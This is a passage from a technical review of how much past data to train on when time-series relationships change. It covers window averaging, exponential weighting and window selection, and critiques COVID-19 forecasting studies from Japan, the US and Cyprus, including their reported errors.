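Pesaran and Pick proved that, after a single break in the drift of a random walk, averaging forecasts across windows gives a smaller bias than using the longest of those windows alone. They also compared averaging with estimating the break date, using series of 100 observations with a break 5, 10 or 20 observations before the end. Averaging did better for breaks of up to 0.75 standard deviations of the noise, by 0.11 to 0.16 of the noise variance. At one standard deviation it did worse, by 0.01 to 0.24. The jump in the worked example is exactly one standard deviation, which is close to the size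 at which estimating the break date becomes the better method.

The methods differ much less in the test on real data, which used weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures up to November 2008. The averaged forecasts had a root mean squared error 3% lower than forecasts based on an estimated date of change, but only 0.2% lower than forecasts from an expanding window. Weekly returns are nearly unpredictable, so choosing a good window can improve the forecasts only slightly.

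In the worked example, averaging the 7-day, 14-day, 28-day and full-history forecasts on the log scale gives 1,108 cases. The expected squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the 28-day window alone. Without the jump, both errors would have been 0.09.

### Fading old data out

A sliding window gives a row full weight until the day it drops out. Exponential weighting multiplies a row's weight by a constant γ, slightly below 1, for every day of age. The forecaster then fits the regression by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors.

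The variance formula in Pesaran and Pick's paper makes it possible to compare the two. With a long history, the variance of an exponentially weighted average is σ²(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), the same as that of a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) days. This is the effective sample size:

- γ = 0.95 is worth 39 days.
- γ = 0.99 is worth 199 days.
- γ = 0.931 is worth 28 days.

Exponential weighting keeps the effective sample size at the same level however long the record becomes, so its forecasts stay somewhat less accurate than forecasts from the full history if the coefficients never change.

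Matching the variance does not match the response to a break. After n days, a share γⁿ of the weight is still on old data, against (w − n)/w in a sliding window. With γ = 0.931 and a 28-day window, the exponential weights hold less stale data for the first 22 days and more after that. The sliding window is clean on day 28, when the exponential weights still put 14% on the old growth rate. The expected squared errors in the worked example are:

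| Rule | 7 days after the jump | 30 days after | No jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Sliding window, 28 days | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.931 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average of 7, 14, 28 days and full history | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Later data only, true date known | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Both alternatives forecast better than the 28-day window in the first week and no worse in calm periods. The average does worse later because the decline continues to affect one of its four members for months.

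Choosing γ is as hard as choosing a window width. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations for 100 observations, γ = 0.95 forecast better than averaging over windows when the break was large and worse when it was small. The reverse was true for γ = 0.99. In *Adaptive forecasting*, Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios describe an R package that chooses γ for each forecast by minimising the squared one-step errors over a recent stretch of observations, 50 by default. Standard exponential-smoothing software usually chooses γ from the whole history, so conditions long past influence how fast the model discounts older data.

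A weighted average alone misses short-run patterns, so the package can fit an autoregression to the leftover errors. In a simulated series with a slowly moving mean and negatively correlated noise, that step cut the mean squared error from 0.39 to 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who knew the whole process.

### A rolling window for coefficients that drift

Inoue and colleagues designed their rule for coefficients that change smoothly instead of jumping. It runs in two steps:

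1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test finds no change, train on the full history.
2. Otherwise, fit a pilot regression in which each coefficient can follow a straight-line trend, on a fairly long window chosen by cross-validation. Then try a range of ordinary sliding windows and keep the one whose forecast is closest to the pilot's.

The pilot estimate can stand in for the unknown true coefficients because its fitted trend removes most of the lag that an ordinary window has at the end of the sample. Inoue and colleagues proved that, as the series grows, choosing the window using the pilot becomes as good as choosing it using the true coefficients. The proof covers regressions on past values of the series and multi-step forecasts, both of which an epidemic autoregression needs.

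However, the rule works poorly in the first days of a new wave. In their simulations, the shortest candidate window for T observations was 1.5 × T^(2/3), with a minimum of 20. For the 207 days in the worked example, that gives 52 days, which is far too long when the jump happened only a week ago. The rule also chooses one width for all coefficients, and they warn that it will do worse with many inputs.

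They tested the rule on quarterly US data from 1984 to 2014 against a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth, its errors were often 1.3 to 7.7% lower. For inflation, it hardly ever beat the fixed window at short horizons, which they explain by showing that the inflation coefficients were mostly stable. It also did less well in the 2007–09 recession, which they attribute to an outlier. Epidemic series contain many outliers, caused by holiday backlogs and changes in testing, for example.

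### Weights that favour similar periods

All the rules so far treat recent data as the most relevant. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, let the weight of each past observation follow any pattern that a few parameters can describe, and choose the parameters by cross-validation. One version uses exponential decay, and another weights recession months differently from months of growth, however long ago they were.

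The second version did well at forecasting US industrial production from January 2008 to June 2009. With 50 years of training data, cross-validation gave recession months about 11 times the weight of other months. Three-month-ahead forecasts from an autoregression then had a root mean squared error 19% lower than with equal weights and 14% lower than with the best single window. With 25 years of data, some one-month-ahead forecasts were up to 22% worse than with equal weights, though the difference was not statistically significant. The evaluation period used to choose the weights contained only eight recession months.

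Artemova and colleagues used exponential decay to forecast two economic series one step ahead at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. One was a daily index of economic policy uncertainty, which jumped in March 2020. From February to May, their forecasts of this index had an error 24% lower than forecasts using equal weights over a 550-day window. The average decay rate, 0.854, corresponds to an effective sample of only about 13 days. A single sliding window of well-chosen width did equally well, so the gain came from discounting old data quickly and not from the shape of the weights. For the other series, a weekly index of economic activity that fell sharply and soon began to recover, the gain over equal weights was 2% and could have been due to chance.

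Neither series counts infections, but an epidemic forecaster could try adapting the recession weights by giving more weight to the growth phases of earlier waves when cases start to rise. The forecaster would have to know the current phase. The recession weights have the same problem because official US recession dates are published long after the fact, and Artemova and colleagues tested a predicted recession indicator as a substitute.

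### Change points in COVID-19 curves

Jiang, Zhao and Shao (2020), in *Time series analysis of COVID-19 infection curve*, modelled the logarithm of cumulative cases and deaths as connected straight lines that join on the dates when the growth rate changed. They found these dates with a test that does not require a separate estimate of how strongly the daily errors are correlated, which is hard to get from a short series, and used them to date the phases of the epidemic in 30 countries. To forecast, they extrapolated from the data after the latest change point, and they reported promising results for cumulative deaths in the United States.

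Cumulative counts make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because most of the total is already known. If a country has recorded 100,000 deaths and 7,000 more follow in the next week, a forecast of 3,500 new deaths is off by 50% for the week but by only about 3% for the total. Cumulative counts also make a second wave harder to detect, because the new cases add to a large total and barely change its slope at first.

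Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020), in *Short-term forecasting of the coronavirus pandemic*, published real-time forecasts of confirmed cases and deaths from mid-March 2020. Instead of committing to a single break date, they used machine learning to extract a flexible trend from windows of data, then extrapolated it a short way ahead under constraints. Their method assumes that the recent trend is informative about the next few days, but nothing about how the virus spreads or whether restrictions work. Early in the pandemic, these forecasts were more accurate than those of some epidemiological models. Because that comparison tests a whole forecasting system against models of a different kind, it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the treatment of breaks.

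## Models fitted once and models refitted: Japan and the arrival of Omicron

Two studies from 2025 compared a model fitted once with a version refitted as the COVID-19 pandemic went on. One covers Greater Tokyo and the other the United States. Both test periods include the arrival of Omicron in the winter of 2021–22. The refitted version forecast better in both studies, but neither shows how much old data a forecaster should drop.

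### Blog words and phone locations in Greater Tokyo

*A Forecast Model for COVID-19 Spread Trends Using Blog and GPS Data* (Susuta, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) forecasts infections in Tokyo and seven nearby prefectures seven days ahead. The target was the natural logarithm of total new cases over the latest seven days. The 632 candidate inputs were 600 daily frequencies of words that appeared with "corona" in Japanese blog posts, and 32 counts from phone GPS data of people at home, at work, on the move or staying elsewhere.

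They shifted each candidate back by 7 to 28 days and kept the shift at which its rises and falls best matched those of cases. They then dropped weakly correlated series, near-duplicates, and series whose link to cases was better explained by another variable. Seven inputs remained: the words for "disaster", "strain", "spread", "hospitalisation", "impact" and "cancellation", and the number of people on the move in the evening. Past case counts were not among the inputs.

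The frozen model was a linear regression on these seven inputs, trained on data from 1 June 2020 to 31 May 2021 and tested on data from 1 June 2021 to 12 October 2022. It forecast the fifth wave, in the summer of 2021, fairly well, but its later forecasts were badly wrong. One reason was that bloggers largely stopped writing "spread" after January 2022. The word had a positive coefficient, so its decline lowered the forecasts while Omicron was increasing infections.

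Susuta and colleagues refitted their model before each test wave on the two latest completed waves, selecting the variables again as well as re-estimating the coefficients. No input appeared in more than one of the three resulting models. "PCR test" and "ban" were inputs for the fifth wave, "beer" and "go out" for the sixth, and "positive" and the number of people at work for the seventh. The inputs may have changed because what people discussed changed. But a search through thousands of shifted series on less than a year of strongly correlated daily data will also find chance matches, which change with every new sample.

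The refitted model had a test-period MAE of 2.012, compared with 2.360 for the frozen one. It also matched the direction of the trend on 89.0% of days, compared with 77.4% for the frozen model. These shares were 78.4% and 70.5% for forecasts 14 days ahead, and 75.2% and 65.7% for forecasts 21 days ahead.

### How large the errors were

The target is a logarithm, so an MAE of 2.012 means the forecast typically missed by a factor of e^2.012, or about 7.5. If the true number was 1,000, a typical forecast was around 7,500 or 130. The frozen model typically missed by a factor of about 10.6.

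Repeating this week's total as the forecast would almost certainly have done much better. That forecast is wrong by a factor of 7.5 only if cases rise or fall by that factor within a week, which cannot happen week after week for 16 months. In the worked example, where cases grow by 7% a day, its error is only 0.49 on the log scale. Susuta and colleagues' models could not start from the current number of cases because none of their inputs contained it. The researchers suggest adding past case counts.

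The published errors also conflict. The running text gives the frozen model's MAE as 0.189 over the training year and 2.504 over the test period, but the table comparing the two models gives 2.360 for the test period. A table about the frozen model alone gives 2.360 for the training year and 2.012 for the test period, a row probably copied by mistake from the comparison of the two models. Susuta and colleagues describe the improvement from refitting as about 10%, but the refitted model's test error of 2.012 is 15% lower than 2.360 and 20% lower than 2.504. The refitted model has the lower error on either figure, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

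The direction scores are more impressive than the MAE, but they overstate what a forecaster could have known. To score direction, Susuta and colleagues labelled each day of the observed and forecast curves as part of a rise or a fall, ignoring reversals shorter than 28 days. Nobody can apply that label on the day itself, because it depends on the following weeks. The 89% therefore measures how well two finished curves agree, not the chance that a warning issued seven days ahead would have been right. The more common direction accounted for 56% to 63% of the days in each test wave, so always naming it would have scored about 60%.

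### Refitting, reselecting and the length of history

The refitted model differed from the frozen one in both its variables and its training data, so the main comparison can't separate the two effects. In an appendix, Susuta and colleagues added a version that kept the frozen model's seven variables and re-estimated only the coefficients. They also tried training on three waves instead of two.

| Model | Training data | Test MAE (log scale) | Days with the right direction |
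|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | One year | 2.360 | 77.4% |
| Same variables, new coefficients | Two waves | 2.123 | 64.5% |
| Same variables, new coefficients | Three waves | 2.092 | 79.2% |
| New variables and coefficients | Two waves | 2.012 | 89.0% |
| New variables and coefficients | Three waves | 2.001 | 89.2% |

Re-estimating the coefficients of the old variables accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in MAE. It did not improve the direction score, and on two waves the score was worse than the frozen model's. Most of the gain in direction came from choosing new variables.

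In both pairs of rows, the longer training window did at least as well as the shorter one. The only large difference was in the direction score of the model with the old variables, which rose from 64.5% to 79.2%. The data began in June 2020, so three waves were the whole record available for forecasting the fifth wave. A full-history refit would have included one more wave for the sixth and two more for the seventh. Susuta and colleagues did not run one, so how it would have compared is unknown. Their results give no sign that less history was better, but three test waves in one region are too few to detect a small difference either way.

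Even the two-wave window covered roughly seven to twelve months, based on the national wave dates in *Simple mathematical model for predicting COVID-19 outbreaks in Japan*, while the frozen model was trained on one year of data. The refitted model's advantage was that its data were more recent.

### Wave boundaries known only in hindsight

Susuta and colleagues located the waves using the complete series. They fitted the regression for each test wave only to earlier data, but the refitted model used its new coefficients starting on the first day of that wave. A forecaster working in real time cannot tell on that day that the previous wave has ended.

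For live use, they describe a rule that keeps the old model until cases have risen or fallen steadily for 28 days, then sets the boundary and retrains. At the worked example's growth rate of 0.07, cases would grow sevenfold in that time. They did not publish scores for this real-time version, which would probably have done worse in the opening weeks of each wave, when forecasts matter most.

Refitting at wave boundaries also did not prepare the model for Omicron. By the national dates, Japan's sixth wave ran from 29 November 2021 to 19 June 2022. The refitted model forecast all of it with coefficients fitted to the fourth and fifth waves, before Omicron had spread in Japan. The seventh wave was the first for which the training data included Omicron, and the model forecast too many infections. The word "positive" had a large positive coefficient, and several other words had negative ones.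 Bloggers kept using "positive" but used the others less, so the forecast rose. Susuta and colleagues also found that the inputs chosen for the seventh wave were not significantly better than randomly generated series.

### A compartmental model fitted before Omicron

Shams Eddin, El Hajj and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Different Compartmental Models for Predicting COVID-19 Progression*, tested models that divide the population into groups and use equations to describe how fast people move between them. The simplest, SIR, has three groups: susceptible, infected and recovered. SEAIRD adds people who have been exposed but are not yet infectious, infected people without symptoms, and the dead. Although these models are not regressions, their parameters play the same role as regression coefficients, and a new variant can make them out of date too.

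The study fitted SEAIRD's parameters once to US data and then simulated 120 days from 1 November 2021. The table shows the average difference between forecast and actual infections in each month. The numbers are too large to refer to new daily cases and seem to refer to everyone infected at the time, as the study assumes an infection lasts 14 days.

| Month | SEAIRD, fitted once | SIR |
|---|---|---|
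| November 2021 | +0.69 million | +0.72 million |
| December 2021 | −0.89 million | +2.67 million |
| January 2022 | −9.71 million | −1.27 million |
| February 2022 | −3.50 million | +7.01 million |

SEAIRD's forecast was too low on every day of January and February, and its peak was 79 days off. Infections peaked around mid-January and the simulation stopped at the end of February, so the forecast peak must have been too early, at about the first day of the forecast, which means the model predicted essentially no winter wave.

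The cause was that Shams Eddin and colleagues optimised the parameters on infections from before the variant-driven surge, so the transmission rate reflected earlier conditions. When Omicron raised the true rate, the simulation could not adjust because it did not use new case counts. An autoregression with frozen parameters is less vulnerable to this problem because it still takes the latest counts as inputs.

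They also ran a version that recalibrated its parameters every five days. Its curve stayed close to the actual one and peaked at nearly the same time and height. They show this result only in a graph, without a numerical error, and do not say how much past data each recalibration used.

The frozen model had to forecast the January peak about 75 days ahead, while the recalibrated one had to forecast only the five days until its next update. Overestimating the daily growth rate by 0.05 makes a five-day forecast 28% too high, but it makes a 75-day forecast more than 40 times too high if growth is uninterrupted. A model that restarts from current data every five days will therefore look accurate on such a graph even if its parameters are poor. A fair test would compare the two at the same horizon, for example by restarting the frozen model from the latest counts every five days without changing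 its parameters.

Shams Eddin and colleagues recommend recalibrated models for short-term decisions and non-adaptive ones, such as SIR, for long-term planning. Their evidence for the second recommendation is weak. SIR's November forecast of the January Omicron peak was roughly right and much closer than SEAIRD's, but its parameters were set in advance to give a reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects) of 1.6, not estimated from the autumn's data. In the run from 1 April 2021, SIR overestimated infections in July 2021 by an average of 14.8 million, compared with 0.7 million for SEAIRD. A later section covers SIR models refitted on sliding windows, whose transmission rate is not fixed in advance.

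### Why beating a frozen model is not enough

Replacing a frozen model with a sliding window both adds new data to the fit and removes old data. An expanding window adds new data but drops nothing, so comparing it with a frozen model shows the effect of new data, and comparing it with a sliding window shows the effect of dropping old data. Machine-learning papers often call training once "offline" and continued training "online", as in the Cyprus study in the next section.

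The growth-rate model from the worked example shows how misleading the frozen comparison can be. The table gives the mean squared error of a seven-day forecast on the log scale when the daily noise is the same as before, the growth rate changed after 200 days, and another 200 days have passed since.

| Training scheme | Growth rate rose by 0.02 | Growth rate rose by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen on the first 200 days | 0.092 | 0.56 |
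| Sliding window, 28 days | 0.088 | 0.09 |
| Expanding window, 400 days | 0.076 | 0.19 |

The sliding window has a lower error than the frozen model in both columns. After the small change, the expanding window, which uses the full history, has a lower error still, because the noise in a 28-day average adds more error than the bias remaining in the full-history average. After the large change, the sliding window has less than half the expanding window's error. A researcher who tested only the frozen and sliding schemes would recommend the 28-day window in both cases, which would be a mistake after the small change.

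A model fitted only once can also forecast poorly because it was fitted early, on very little data. In the run from 1 March 2020, Shams Eddin and colleagues' SEAIRD model overestimated infections in June by an average of 1.5 million. They attributed this to overfitting, because the model had many parameters and few observations. Refitting it later would have helped even if transmission had stayed constant.

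### Choosing the training length for Japanese hospital data

Takumi Uchida and Kenichi Yoshida used training on all the data as their comparison. In *Concept Drift in Japanese COVID-19 Infection Data* (2022), they analysed daily figures from Japan and attributed the difficulty of forecasting them to the lockdown, vaccination and new variants. "Concept drift" is the machine-learning term for a change in the relationship that a model has learned, which includes regime changes. *A brute force tuning of training length for concept drift* (2023) extends this work and describes a method called SELECT.

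SELECT fits the same model to training windows of every possible length, from only the most recent data to the full record, and keeps the length with the lowest error. It repeats this at each date, so the window can grow in calm periods and shrink after a change. Unlike the tests for breaks in the previous section, it needs no threshold for detecting a change.

Uchida and Yoshida applied it to three ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large coefficients. These predicted hospital patients from new infections, severe cases from hospital patients, and deaths from severe cases. The data ran from 2020 to early 2022. Because daily infections ranged from almost none to very large numbers, they used the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the forecast's error by that of a simple benchmark.

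SELECT was more accurate than training on the entire dataset in all three regressions. The paper compares them in graphs without printed error values, so the size of the gain is unclear. Errors were large around August 2021, when Japan was vaccinating quickly, and again around December 2021, when Omicron emerged. The paper reports that earlier data did not help the regressions for hospital patients and severe cases in either period.

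A short window suits these regressions because their main coefficient can change over time. It is roughly the share of infected people who go to hospital, or of patients who become severely ill, and vaccination lowers that share, as it probably did in the Bordeaux study.

The result has one serious weakness because the full history is among the lengths SELECT can choose. If the length is picked using errors from the same days on which the forecasts are judged, SELECT cannot do worse than the full history, whatever the data. If it is picked using errors from earlier days only, the method is a form of the cross-validation described in the previous section, and the improvement is evidence that dropping old data helped. Uchida and Yoshida do not specify in their written description which days they used.

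They do give numbers for an artificial dataset of 300 points, each labelled true or false. The labels depended on one variable for the first 100 points and on another for the last 100, with a gradual change in between. A decision tree trained on all past data classified 76.2% of the points correctly. With SELECT it reached 93.7%, and with the best of three standard drift detectors 92.3%. The difference between these two is about four of the 300 points, which could easily be chance. Dropping old data made a much larger difference, but here the old rule had become completely wrong, whereas a new variant usually leaves part of the earlier relationship intact.

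## Cyprus, 2020 to 2022: training history for a neural network and an autoregression

Stylianides, Malialis and Kolios (2023), at the University of Cyprus, also found that an updated model beat a frozen one, and they then varied how much past data the updated model trained on. *A Study of Data-driven Methods for Adaptive Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases* forecasts daily cases in Cyprus, which has about a million people, 1, 7 and 14 days ahead, using data from 15 October 2020 to 8 October 2022. The main model was a neural network, which passes recent counts through layers of weighted sums and can learn curved relationships that a linear regression misses. The baseline was an autoregression.

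Cyprus had five waves in this period, and nearly every one brought a new variant. *Unraveling the Dynamics of Omicron (BA.1, BA.2, and BA.5) Waves* (Chrysostomou, Vrancken and colleagues, 2023) lists them as B.1.258 in the winter of 2020–21, Alpha in spring 2021, Delta that summer, Omicron BA.1 and BA.2 in the winter and spring of 2021–22, and Omicron BA.5 in summer 2022. The largest change came with the first Omicron wave. According to *Introduction, Spread and Impact of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variants* (Richter, Koptides and colleagues, 2022), laboratories first detected BA.1 in Cyprus on 10 December 2021, and it was dominant by the first week of January. The share of the population with a confirmed infection rose from about 15% to more than 57% in five months.

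### A queue of past examples

The network takes the last W daily counts as inputs and forecasts the next D days, so W is the look-back window. The training window is a queue of M past examples. Each day, the algorithm does the following:

1. It reads the new count, which completes the outcome of the forecast made D days ago.
2. It adds that example, meaning the W inputs and the D outcomes, to the queue. A full queue drops its oldest example.
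3. It trains the network on the queue, starting from yesterday's weights.
4. It forecasts the next D days from the latest W counts.

For a 14-day forecast made on 10 January 2022 with W = 7, the newest example in the queue has the counts of 21 to 27 December as inputs and those of 28 December to 10 January as outcomes. Stylianides and colleagues date the Omicron wave from 19 December, so the first example whose outcomes all fell within the wave entered the queue on 1 January. With M = 360, it was one of 360 examples in the queue that day.

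This wait keeps future data out of the training. Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Continuous Evolution Pool* that some earlier tests of continually updated forecasters gave the models part of the next outcome in advance. But the wait also means that on 10 January the algorithm does not use the 13 days of outcomes already known for the forecast made on 28 December. *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes newer methods that train on such partial outcomes immediately.

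Step 3 makes the queue different from a sliding-window regression, which starts afresh every day. The network's weights carry over, so even with M = 1 they retain traces of older data. The simplest possible model, a single constant a, shows how those traces fade. Training moves a against the slope of the squared error (a − y)² by a step α, which gives

a ← (1 − 2α)a + 2αy

This is exponential weighting with γ = 1 − 2α. With α = 0.01, the effective sample size is 99 days, although the queue holds only one example. A real network doesn't follow this formula exactly, but training with M = 1 still uses much more than one day of data.

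The longest queue, which held up to 360 examples, kept the full history for the first half of the study. With W = 7 and D = 14, it could not fill up before 29 October 2021, so it behaved like an expanding window through the first three waves. Stylianides and colleagues did not test a queue that never drops examples.

### Updated daily against frozen

The frozen network trained once, on one month of data, while the updated network trained every day with M = 1. The table gives the MAE in cases per day, averaged over ten runs with different random starting weights, with the standard deviation in brackets.

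| Horizon | Frozen | Updated daily |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 767.9 (405.3) | 186.1 (47.4) |
| 7 days | 598.7 (59.4) | 342.3 (48.0) |
| 14 days | 686.7 (47.2) | 524.2 (42.1) |

Updating the network cut its 7-day error by 43%, a gap of about five standard deviations. But the frozen network is a very weak baseline, because it was trained on about 30 days of data from a period of low counts and then used to forecast the Omicron wave. Its error was also largest for the next day, which should be the easiest to forecast, and varied enormously between runs, so poor training must explain part of the error, whatever effect the variants had. Comparisons with a frozen model, including this one, are not evidence for dropping old data.

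### Look-back of 7, 14 and 30 days

Stylianides and colleagues then varied the look-back W, still with M = 1. For 7-day forecasts, the MAE was 342.3 (48.0) with a 7-day look-back, 378.0 (43.5) with 14 days and 350.6 (38.9) with 30 days. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations in parentheses. For next-day forecasts, the MAE was 186.1 with 7 days, 343.9 with 14 days and 187.8 with 30 days. The standard deviation at 14 days was 258.0, so some of those runs must have failed. The training settings are a more likely cause than the epidemic, because the 7-day and 30-day look-backs did not fail.

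The paper attributes the good results with 7 days of training history to more recent data, and speculates that 30 days helped during waves by showing the network more fluctuations. The differences are too small to need either explanation.

### Memory of 1 to 360 examples

The memory experiments are the most relevant to choosing a training window. Stylianides and colleagues ran them with two kinds of input. For 14-day forecasts, the input was the raw counts of the last 7 days. For 7-day forecasts, it was 20 features computed over the last 14 days, such as the highest daily count, the strictness of school closures, weekly deaths and the number of cases among vaccinated people. The entries are mean absolute errors (MAE), with standard deviations over ten runs.

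| Examples in the queue | Raw counts, 14-day forecasts | 20 features, 7-day forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524.2 (42.1) | 284.7 (11.1) |
| 30 | 570.0 (35.7) | 513.8 (13.4) |
| 90 | 505.9 (50.7) | 622.8 (3.7) |
| 180 | 428.7 (35.2) | 702.7 (2.0) |
| 240 | 445.1 (40.4) | 696.7 (3.5) |
| 360 | 418.7 (46.1) | 651.0 (2.2) |

With raw counts, the longest memory cut the error by 20%. The error did not fall steadily as memory grew, since a queue of 30 was worse than a queue of one, and the results from 180 examples upwards are too close to rank. Long memory reduced the MAE from 413.6 to 329.3 in calm periods and from 1011.1 to 820.7 in waves. The improvement in waves is surprising if old data mislead a model after a regime change. *Online Learning with Adaptive Rebalancing in Nonstationary Environments* (Malialis, Panayiotou and Polycarpou, 2020), an earlier study from the same group on classifying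 data streams, gave the usual advice that large windows suit gradual change and small ones suit abrupt change.

With the features, the error more than doubled, although at M = 1 they had reduced the 7-day MAE from 342.3 to 284.7. With 90 examples or more, the network was worse than the frozen network trained on one month of raw counts.

### Why memory helped one setup and hurt the other

Stylianides and colleagues say the effect of memory is unclear and leave it to future work. What follows is conjecture, though some of it can be checked against their numbers.

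For raw counts, the full history probably helped because the network was learning a pattern that still holds after the variant changes. Seven daily counts show whether cases are rising, and earlier waves contain examples of rises that continued. The network has many weights to estimate and gains only one new example a day, so including old examples reduces the variance. They add little bias if growth looks alike in every wave.

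The features may have become outdated faster. Nine of the 20 depend on vaccination, such as the number of people with a second dose or the cases among the unvaccinated. These numbers meant something different in early 2021, when few people had a dose, than in 2022. A later study by the group is consistent with this explanation. *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios, 2025) found that removing the vaccination data left the forecasts as good or better, and noted that the first and second doses were given mainly in the training period rather than the test period.

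Stale features can't be the whole explanation, because the errors also look like a fault in training. With 90 or more examples, the feature network's MAPE on calm days was between 108% and 158%. Underestimates alone can't push the MAPE above 100%, so the network must have forecast far too many cases on many of those days. Its ten runs were also nearly identical, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 cases. Both results would occur if the network had learned to forecast something close to the average of its queue.

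The squared-error loss makes this more likely. A 10% error on a day with 5,000 cases adds 100 times as much to the loss as a 10% error on a day with 500. Wave days therefore dominate the training for as long as they stay in a long queue. But the raw-count network was trained with the same loss function and didn't collapse, so the loss can be at most part of the cause.

Memory size may also have changed the amount of training. Stylianides and colleagues list a mini-batch size of one, which normally means one weight update per example. A queue of 360 would then produce 360 times as many updates a day as a queue of one, and a learning rate that suits one can be badly wrong for the other.

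The design can't separate these explanations, because the two setups differ in inputs, look-back and horizon. Stylianides and colleagues also write that the network's architecture, learning rate, regularisation (the penalty on large weights) and number of training passes varied slightly between experiments. Testing both kinds of input at the same horizon and with the same settings would have shown whether the features were the cause.

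### The one-lag autoregression

The baseline was ARIMA, with one lag, no differencing and no past forecast errors. With those orders it is an autoregression with a single input, today's count. Its forecast h days ahead is

μ + φʰ(y(t) − μ)

where μ is the average level and φ says how much of today's distance from that average remains a day later. If φ is below 1, the forecast always moves back towards the average. Suppose that μ is 1,000, that φ is 0.95 and that cases have climbed to 3,000. The forecast is 2,900 for tomorrow and 1,975 for two weeks ahead, even if cases have doubled in the past week. The model has no growth among its inputs, so it can respond to a wave only through today's count and through new estimates of μ and φ.

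Stylianides and colleagues report that ARIMA did best with a 30-day window at every horizon, compared with 7 and 14 days, but they don't give the errors. A model with one lag can't use a 30-day look-back, so this is probably the training window. If so, the longest window was best for the simplest model too. That fits Pesaran and Timmermann's finding that short windows make an autoregression underestimate persistence. The best window could be much longer than 30 days, since they tested nothing longer.

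The comparison by wave uses the network's best settings, which for 14-day forecasts were raw counts, a 7-day look-back and a queue of 360. The entries are mean absolute errors (MAE), with the standard deviation over ten runs for the network.

| Wave and main variant | Network, next day | ARIMA, next day | Network, 14 days | ARIMA, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, B.1.258 | 167.3 (131.5) | 103.5 | 247.6 (29.2) | 142.9 |
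| 2, Alpha | 168.2 (174.4) | 123.5 | 339.8 (50.5) | 246.3 |
| 3, Delta | 206.4 (264.4) | 128.4 | 392.5 (58.8) | 297.9 |
| 4, Omicron BA.1 and BA.2 | 529.1 (13.8) | 557.1 | 1209.0 (153.5) | 1433.5 |
| 5, Omicron BA.5 | 371.5 (18.2) | 385.4 | 767.4 (65.4) | 569.3 |

For forecasts 14 days ahead, the network's error was 16% lower in wave 4 and between 32% and 73% higher in the other four waves. For next-day forecasts, the network was slightly better in waves 4 and 5 and clearly worse in the first three.

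The gain in wave 4 is an average over ten runs. ARIMA's error of 1433.5 is about one and a half standard deviations above the network's mean error, so roughly one run in 14 would have done worse than ARIMA if the network's errors are normally distributed. A health agency would have had to accept that risk or average several networks.

The network probably did better in wave 4 because cases rose far above any earlier level, which made a return to the average the wrong forecast. It probably did worse in the early waves because it had little training data. When wave 1 began on 13 December 2020, a network forecasting 14 days ahead had at most 40 training examples, while a one-lag autoregression has only μ and φ to estimate, plus the size of the noise. The network's weakness in wave 5 is harder to explain, because the queue was full by then. The huge Omicron counts still in the queue may have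 pushed the forecasts up, but the published results don't include the direction of the errors.

Over the whole period, the two models had almost the same MAE at 14 days, 418.7 (46.1) for the network and 412.7 for ARIMA. The gap in MAPE was larger, with 42.8% for ARIMA and 58.9% for the network. Stylianides and colleagues conclude that their framework performs well during outbreaks, but for 14-day forecasts their table supports this only for the Omicron winter. ARIMA also needed no choice of architecture, learning rate or queue length.

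### Cleaning and averaging the data

Stylianides and colleagues removed all days with fewer than 100 cases to reduce noise. This was one of three data preparation steps that used knowledge a forecaster would not have had, since nobody can know two weeks ahead that a day will fall below 100. A network that forecast 400 cases for a day with 60 would not be penalized, because the scores exclude that day. Removing days also means that seven consecutive values can span more than a week, which disturbs the weekly cycle.

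They also divided all counts by the highest count in the series, which came in 2022. This scaling makes no difference to a least-squares autoregression, but it can affect how fast a network learns. They chose the network's look-back and queue length using errors from the same two years on which they compared it with ARIMA. They chose ARIMA's window in the same way, though from far fewer options.

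The printed dates and averages also contain errors. The paper says wave 4 ended on 7 January 2022, but Komodromos and colleagues, who use the same dates for the other waves, give 7 April. The paper's results must have been calculated with the April date. Weighting ARIMA's 14-day errors by the length of each wave gives an average of 838 if wave 4 ended in April and 480 if it ended in January, and the published average is 861.6. With the April date, waves cover about a third of the two years, but the published overall errors match a calculation in which they cover about a sixth. The overall errors therefore seem to give waves too little weight, so the separate results for waves and calm periods are safer to use.

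The main limitation is that the data cover one country and one Omicron winter. The ten runs show how much the results depend on random starting weights, but not how much they would change in another epidemic. A ranking based on wave 4 reflects a single event.

### Later studies by the same group

The group's next study, *Pandemic infection forecasting through compartmental model and learning-based approaches* (Karapitta, Kasis and colleagues, 2024), used the sliding window in a compartmental model rather than following up the memory question. The model divided the population of Cyprus into eight groups, separating vaccinated from unvaccinated people. The researchers re-estimated four infection rates every day from the latest 7 or 14 days, between September 2020 and March 2022. For forecasts a week ahead, carrying the latest rates forward unchanged gave a MAPE of 9.90% (standard deviation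 8.05% across forecasts). Forecasting the rates with neural networks, updated daily on the newest example without a queue, gave 5.04% (7.03%).

When the rates were carried forward, the 7-day window forecast more accurately than the 14-day window on every day of the forecast. The rate estimated from 14 days changed more slowly as Omicron took over around January 2022, the same lag as in the worked example.

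The 5.04% error is not comparable with the errors of 40% and more in the 2023 study. Karapitta and colleagues forecast the number of people currently infected, not new cases. They assumed that an infection lasts 14 days, so about half of the people infected a week from now are already infected. They also used hindsight to prepare the data. Before carrying the rates forward, they compared each rate with the median of its series to find outliers, which they replaced. For the networks, they removed outliers after looking at plots of the data.

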